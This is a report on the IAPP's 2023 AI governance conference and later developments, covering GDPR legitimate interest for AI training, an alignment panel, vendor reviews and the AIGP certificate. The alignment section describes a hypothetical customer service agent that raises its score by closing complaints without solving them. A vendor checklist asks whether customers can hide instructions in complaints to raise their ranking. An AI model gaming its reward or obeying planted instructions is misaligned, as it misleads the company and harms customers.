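The third test decides most of the difficult cases. CNIL's *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests to develop an AI system* (2026) gives two examples. A company that wants to build a tool against property fraud has a commercial interest, but the public also benefits from less fraud, which strengthens the company's case. An online coaching service that wants to train a chatbot on its clients' conversations has a much weaker case because clients expect those conversations to stay confidential, so the service has to ask for their consent.

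European regulators have since answered the panel's question with a conditional yes. EDRi's *The EDPB's Rorschach Test* (2025) recounts how the campaign group noyb first filed complaints about Meta, X and others. The Irish regulator then asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, for a common view. The board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) accepted that legitimate interest can support both training and using a model, provided the developer passes the three tests in its particular case. That depends largely on what people could reasonably expect, including whether they know that their data is online. *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, by Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues at the law firm Bird & Bird, said that organisations welcomed the confirmation but had hoped for more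 practical answers.

The board also considered unlawfully trained models, which the US Federal Trade Commission has sometimes ordered developers to delete. If no one could realistically extract personal data from the finished model, the GDPR does not apply to its later operation, and the earlier breach should not affect that operation. If personal data remains in the model, another company that wants to use it should first check how the developer obtained the data. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to show that their models are anonymous. The board leaves national authorities to judge these claims case by case.

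Regulators later gave more practical answers. CNIL's guidance, first published in June 2025, treats legitimate interest as the usual legal ground for AI development. But it rules out collecting data from websites whose owners object to scraping, for example through a robots.txt file, which lists the parts of a site that automated programs should not access. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public consultation, recommends filtering out unneeded personal data and deleting or anonymising the rest as soon as possible.

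The clearest limit so far came on 4 December 2026, after several large technology companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could reach through users' email and messaging accounts. In its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), Ireland's Data Protection Commission says that such training is "not compliant with the GDPR" and that the companies have promised not to do it. One of its concerns was that the people corresponding with these users probably don't know an agent is reading their messages. The statement is not a formal ruling, so no company has yet tested the regulator's view in court.

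EU lawmakers may now loosen the rules. On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed a negotiating position on amending the GDPR. A new Article 88bis would let companies use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest. Developers often rely on that ground already, and KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that the article would settle a legal dispute over whether they may. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the change "digital expropriation" and argues that it would make almost any use of personal data lawful as long as AI was involved.

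The disagreement is over the third test. If the article only confirms that legitimate interest is available, a developer would still have to weigh its interest against people's rights, much as regulators require now. noyb reads the article as presuming that the balance favours the company, and says the safeguards it mentions are duties that would apply anyway. The position is not yet law. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the trilogue can begin only after that.

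### Alignment and European law

Cornelia Kutterer, the AI Regulation Chair's senior research fellow, organised the second panel, "The Alignment problem in AI viewed through the lens of European law", for the morning of 3 November. The alignment problem is the difficulty of making AI systems pursue what people want. Developers can't write down everything people care about, so they train a system towards something they can measure. If a company rewards an AI customer service agent for closing complaints quickly, the agent may learn to close them without solving anything, and doing so will raise its score.

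This was an unusual subject for a privacy event because the usual privacy questions don't cover it. Even if the company in the example had obtained all its data lawfully, kept it secure and treated every group of customers equally, the agent would still do the wrong thing. To find the fault, someone has to compare how the system behaves with what the company meant it to do. In 2023 mostly technical researchers worked on this. One of them, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was on the panel. His research includes when a machine would have reason to let a person switch it off. The other speakers were the secretary general of the European Data Protection Supervisor and a postdoctoral researcher from Eindhoven. *AI Governance Global Conference 2023, Panel 2/2* lists the planned topics as how safety research could feed into AI governance and how the draft AI Act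 dealt with foundation models.

The European Parliament's draft of the AI Act would have required providers to test foundation models for "corrigibility", a term from alignment research for a system's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. The adopted Act has no such test, but its recitals include "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among possible systemic risks. Recitals explain a law without creating duties, but the Act does require providers of the largest models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and this passage helps define those risks. The AI Office supervises that work, so alignment has become a legal matter in Europe that falls mainly outside privacy regulators' responsibilities.

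## What privacy professionals took from the conference

Castic and Ruehr wrote their recap for IAPP members who had missed the Boston conference. Most of it is practical advice on setting up an AI governance programme, which consists of a committee, policies, impact assessments, fairness tests and training. The committee decides how much risk the company will accept and reviews proposed uses of AI. Staff who develop or buy AI need training to know when to ask for a review.

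Many companies were struggling to find the staff and money for AI governance, especially where managers saw it purely as compliance. Castic and Ruehr advised privacy teams to look for allies in the business units that wanted to use AI, and to start with what the company already had. For example, a policy that sorts data by sensitivity can also tell employees which data they may paste into an outside chatbot.

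They advised against blanket bans on AI, because missing a chance to innovate or save work may be a bigger risk to a company than the AI itself. They did not mention that a ban is also hard to enforce when employees can open a chatbot on their own phones. A company can still refuse a particular use, since otherwise there would be little point in testing for fairness.

Castic and Ruehr recommend the G7's guiding principles and code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, but mistakenly credit both to the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Gamboa and colleagues correctly named the G7. The OECD has had its own AI principles since 2019, which may explain the error.

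### Extending a vendor review to an AI feature

Companies that already had a procedure for checking vendors said in Boston that they had updated it to cover AI. Suppose an energy supplier uses helpdesk software that its privacy team approved two years ago, and the vendor now adds an AI feature that ranks customers' complaints by urgency. Because this doesn't require a new contract, it may not occur to anyone to ask for a review. Ashley Casovan, who runs the IAPP's AI Governance Center, describes this problem in a 2026 AdExchanger interview, *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?* She said a system update can suddenly leave a company with an AI chatbot, so the company first has to know where it is using AI.

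If the supplier's policy treats a new AI feature as a reason for a fresh review, the privacy team can add to its existing questionnaire.

| Question in the old review | Question to add for the AI feature |
|---|---|
| What personal data does the vendor receive, and why? | Does the vendor train its models on our customers' complaints? |
| When does the vendor delete the data? | If a model has learned from the data, what does deletion mean? |
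| Who can see the data? | Who checks the ranking, and can that person overrule it? |
| How does the vendor protect the system from attack? | Can a customer push a complaint up the ranking by hiding instructions in it? |
| How will the vendor tell us about a data breach? | How will the vendor tell us about a fault in the model, or a new version? |

Troester-Falk points out in *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk* that removing a person's data from a trained model may require retraining the model or using "unlearning" techniques, which many vendors have not introduced at scale. The supplier can avoid this problem with a contract that forbids the vendor to train on complaints from the supplier's customers.

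To find out whether the ranking is any good, the supplier runs the feature before launch on 500 old complaints that staff sorted by hand. Staff had marked 50 as urgent, and the feature finds 45 of them, or 90%. But ten of the urgent complaints came from customers who write limited English, and it finds only six of those, compared with 39 of the other 40. Ten is a small sample, so the supplier should test more before drawing conclusions. In the meantime, staff can read the low-ranked complaints on the day they arrive. That saves less time, but a customer without heating won't have to wait a week.

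Somebody has to keep checking a sample after launch, because the vendor may change the model. Castic and Ruehr also recommend a clear way for people inside and outside the company to report concerns about AI, like the one for security incidents.

### The company panels

On 2 November, Dennis Hirsch, a law professor at Ohio State University, moderated a panel on reusing privacy procedures for AI. According to the IAPP's *Leveraging privacy procedures to tackle AI governance challenges* (2023), Rohit Chauhan, Patrice Ettinger, Pagona Tsormpatzoudi and Jane Von Kirchbach gave examples of working with product teams and senior executives. Hirsch said companies were preparing for regulation in different ways.

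The next day Julie Brill of Microsoft, Keith Enright of Google, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Rob Sherman of Meta discussed their companies' approaches to AI governance for the SHIFT podcast. All four companies develop large AI models, so they can inspect and change a model in ways that a company like the energy supplier cannot.

Kate Parker, the president of Transcend, wrote up the vendors' panel, where she had appeared with the chief executives of Credo AI and Arthur. An investor from Index Ventures moderated. Parker's main practical point was that many companies don't know what data they hold. They survey staff and enter the answers in a spreadsheet, which records what people believe about the data and can miss what the software actually does with it. This is a real weakness, although Transcend sells an alternative.

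Parker also presented Transcend's "hierarchy of needs" for AI governance, modelled on Maslow's hierarchy of human needs. Its five parts are architecture, auditability, monitoring and alerts, policy enforcement, and insights. The order makes some sense, since a company can hardly enforce a policy on systems it isn't monitoring.

### How far privacy skills carry over

Castic and Ruehr told privacy professionals that "you already have many of the key skills" for AI governance. Azelya Tanriverdi, director of data privacy at Fitch Ratings, has since made the case more fully in IAPP's *Why privacy teams are the missing link in AI governance*. Tanriverdi has never programmed in Python and had to look up many terms when the AI reviews began. But privacy staff have always reviewed systems they could not have built. They ask what a system is for, what data goes into it, how it affects people and what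 happens if it fails, then find the engineer or security specialist who can answer. Tanriverdi argues that most AI governance is this kind of work.

Credo AI argues that such a review can miss some harms. Gamboa and colleagues describe a hiring algorithm that seems unbiased when a company evaluates it alone. When the company runs it alongside other HR systems, it takes in performance reviews that mark down behaviour more common in some groups, and over time it starts to penalise applicants from those groups. The company may have handled all the data properly, and a review before launch might have found nothing, because the fault came later from the connection between two systems. Credo AI concludes that handling data well is not enough, and that companies must set requirements for each system and keep evaluating it.

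Credo AI had a commercial interest in stressing the technical side of the job. But it was also a "foundational supporter" of the IAPP's AI governance work, which gave it a reason not to tell the association's members that they were unsuited to the job. Gamboa and colleagues end by recommending that privacy professionals and AI governance experts work together.

The two positions overlap. Castic and Ruehr included testing and monitoring in the work, and reported that privacy teams did not necessarily own AI governance. At many companies business units owned or shared it, especially where AI was important to the product. Tanriverdi accepts that someone else may have to check the fairness metrics. The positions still differ on how well the person in charge has to understand the specialists' answers. For example, a privacy officer at the energy supplier who asked whether the feature worked would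 have heard that it found 90% of urgent complaints, and might have asked nothing more.

Troester-Falk suggests sorting the work into four groups: keep, learn, redirect and buy. Privacy staff keep familiar tasks, such as deciding whether the company may use data for a new purpose, and learn enough about models to ask what deletion means. They redirect bias-testing methods to data scientists and protection against malicious prompts to the security team. The company buys what it can't build, such as monitoring tools or independent audits. This is sensible, but Troester-Falk acknowledges that in many organisations the teams meant to take the redirected work are overloaded or don't exist, so privacy staff end up doing it themselves.

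*The case for treating AI governance as a standalone imperative* instead recommends setting up a central AI governance team once a company uses enough AI. It is by Sethaphanich, a lawyer for AI governance at McDonald's, and SchianodiCola, an adviser at Credo AI.

Companies differ in which department they put in charge of AI governance. In an IAPP survey published in January 2024, 63% of organisations had given their privacy function some responsibility for it. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, 2025), which used a spring 2024 survey of about 670 people, found that privacy had primary responsibility in 22% of organisations, legal and compliance in another 22%, and IT in 17%. Credo AI published the report jointly with the IAPP, and Fuelle had also co-written Credo AI's post about the Boston conference.

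AdExchanger gives a much higher figure, with 67% of companies placing primary responsibility in the privacy function. In the 2025 report, 67% is the share of respondents whose privacy function led AI governance who felt confident of complying with the EU AI Act. AdExchanger may have confused the two, although its figure could also come from a later survey. Casovan conceded in the interview that surveying privacy professionals "introduces a little bias."

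Job advertisements offer a check from outside the association. *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (Yener, Hassan and Bashir, 2026) analysed 1,143 advertisements for US privacy jobs from summer 2025. "Artificial intelligence" appeared in 51% of them and "AI" in 68 job titles, sometimes added to an existing role, as in "Global Privacy Counsel, AI Governance". Communication came up 1,030 times, while only 96 advertisements mentioned Python. This supports Tanriverdi's view that employers aren't looking mainly for programmers. But because the study searched for privacy jobs, it doesn't show how much AI governance work employers give to people outside the privacy profession.

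### The civil society panel

Besides privacy and the business units, Castic and Ruehr name nine functions that take part in AI governance, including security, HR, procurement and data science. None of them represents the applicants, tenants or customers an AI system makes decisions about. Those people can use the route for reporting concerns, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

A Friday afternoon panel, "Civil Society and Academia: What We're Missing", featured people who work on behalf of those affected by AI or study its harms. The speakers were Ridhi Shetty of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), Michael Akinwumi of the National Fair Housing Alliance, Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist and former White House official. According to CDT, the session was meant to show how advocates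 had led in defining harms, reducing bias and demanding explanations, and what fields such as housing could teach about AI more generally.

Housing is a good example because the person at risk is not the customer. When a landlord buys a tool to screen tenants, the vendor has to satisfy the landlord. An applicant the tool wrongly rejects may never learn why, and so can't correct the mistake. The landlord may not notice the mistake either, since another tenant takes the flat. An internal committee that judges the tool by how much rent goes unpaid would conclude that it works well.

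### Reactions to the conference

The published accounts of the conference are favourable, and most come from people with a stake in it. Parker and Credo AI's chief executive both spoke there. The IAPP published the recap by Castic and Ruehr, who practise privacy law at Hintze Law. A partner from the same firm was a keynote speaker at the IAPP's joint conference in 2026. Some of the speakers also had roles in the association. IAPP (2026) names Montgomery, now at General Motors, as vice chair of its board and thanks Brill as an outgoing director.

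Praise from people with a stake in the conference is weak evidence of how good it was, though readers can still judge their advice, such as a vendor checklist, on its merits. The legal reporter Marathe, who had no such stake, described the sessions as an effort to connect the tools that governments and individuals already have to protect themselves with the ones they will need to develop. This description covers the conference's aim but not whether it succeeded. Privacy professionals' later spending is a better guide to their interest.

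### The AI governance certificate

On 5 March 2024 the IAPP announced the exam for its Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) certificate, priced at $649 for members and $799 for others (IAPP, 2024). J. Trevor Hughes, the association's president, said that over 4,000 people had already signed up for the training. A month later 200 people sat the first exam in Washington, on the last day of the Global Privacy Summit. Swift (2024), in *Critical insights from the IAPP Global Privacy Summit 2024*, took the certificate as a sign that people increasingly saw AI governance as a profession distinct from privacy, though overlapping with it.

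Candidates now have two and three-quarter hours to answer the exam's 100 questions, 85 of which count towards the score. IAPP's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional* notes that since February 2026 the exam has covered AI laws other than the EU AI Act.

It is unclear how many people hold the certificate. The IAPP has granted more than 100,000 certifications, according to White's *Caitlyn Tobey receives the IAPP's 100,000th certification*, but this covers all its certificates, and one person can hold several, as Tobey does with five. A career guide, Tech Jacks Solutions' *IAPP AIGP Certification*, puts the number of AIGP holders at about 4,000 in 2026. That is close to the number of people who had signed up for the training by March 2024, so the figure may count sign-ups instead of certificate holders.

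Employers were slow to ask for the AIGP. Yener and colleagues found it mentioned 16 times in the job advertisements they studied, compared with 373 mentions of the CIPP, the IAPP's long-established privacy certificate. The comparison is a little unfair because the AIGP exam was only a year old and the researchers had searched for privacy jobs. According to *Certification*, four of the IAPP's privacy credentials are accredited under an international standard for bodies that certify people, but the AIGP is not. The IAPP also now has competition from ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security specialists. ISACA is adding its own AI governance credential, Maundrill (2026) reported in October in *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow*.

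The IAPP's research raises doubts about how much one exam can certify. In September 2026 the association published a classification of AI governance jobs, based on its surveys and on job profiles from several regions. Casovan's *AI Governance Skills Framework* divides the work into eight types: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance. A 100-question exam can show that someone knows the main laws and terms, but not that they could also design a fairness test, draft a vendor contract and audit a model.

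### The later conferences

According to Roccia's *What's ahead for EU AI Act*, the IAPP invited proposals for its second AI Governance Global conference in the same week of December 2023 that negotiators agreed on the AI Act. The conference took place in Brussels on 4 and 5 June 2024. It drew about half as many people as the Boston conference, but its keynote speakers included senior executives such as Brad Smith of Microsoft, Matt Brittin of Google and Nick Clegg of Meta, who appeared in conversation with the head of CDT. The IAPP reports much discussion of whether the AI Act could become a global standard, as the GDPR had for privacy.

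The argument about skills continued in Transcend's *4 Lessons You Need To Know from IAPP AI Governance Global 2024* (2024), which calls privacy professionals "best suited" to AI governance. It also identifies a conflict between training AI and data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should use no more personal data than it needs. Developers often want more data to improve a model, so a privacy team that applies this principle may have to argue with them about how much data the model needs.

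When AIGG returned to Boston in September 2025, Venkatasubramanian was one of the four keynote speakers, according to IAPP (2025). Another session drew on more than 70 empirical studies of AI governance in industry. IAPP (2025) says its speakers were also to discuss lessons from the history of privacy work inside companies. According to EDPO's *IAPP AI Governance Global North America 2025* (2025), staff from a data protection firm came away with the impression that US policy had changed less between administrations than people expected. That impression fits the government's purchasing rules, most of which survived, better than it fits President Biden's executive order.

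After the joint Seattle conference in 2026, the IAPP plans to hold another in Vancouver in September 2027. It may have combined AIGG with the autumn privacy conference because members no longer treat AI governance and privacy as separate subjects, or because one large conference is easier to fill than two.

Casovan's account of the association's spring meeting supports the first explanation, although she runs the association's AI governance work and so was partly judging her own programme. The meeting was called the Global Privacy Summit in 2023 and is now the Global Summit. In *AI governance has officially been woven into the IAPP Global Summit*, Casovan (2026) writes that AI "no longer seemed like an addition to a privacy conference." Sessions with practical examples had replaced introductory talks on the AI Act. One panel discussed what should prompt a company to review an AI system again,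 such as a new source of data, a change in what the system does, or a new law.

Casovan also led a discussion on whether financial institutions were building new processes for AI or extending their privacy, legal and risk procedures. Hirsch's panel had discussed much the same choice in 2023. She found "more questions than best practices" at the summit. Some of the newest questions were about using AI agents in governance work, including which reviews agents do better than people and how to train the agents.
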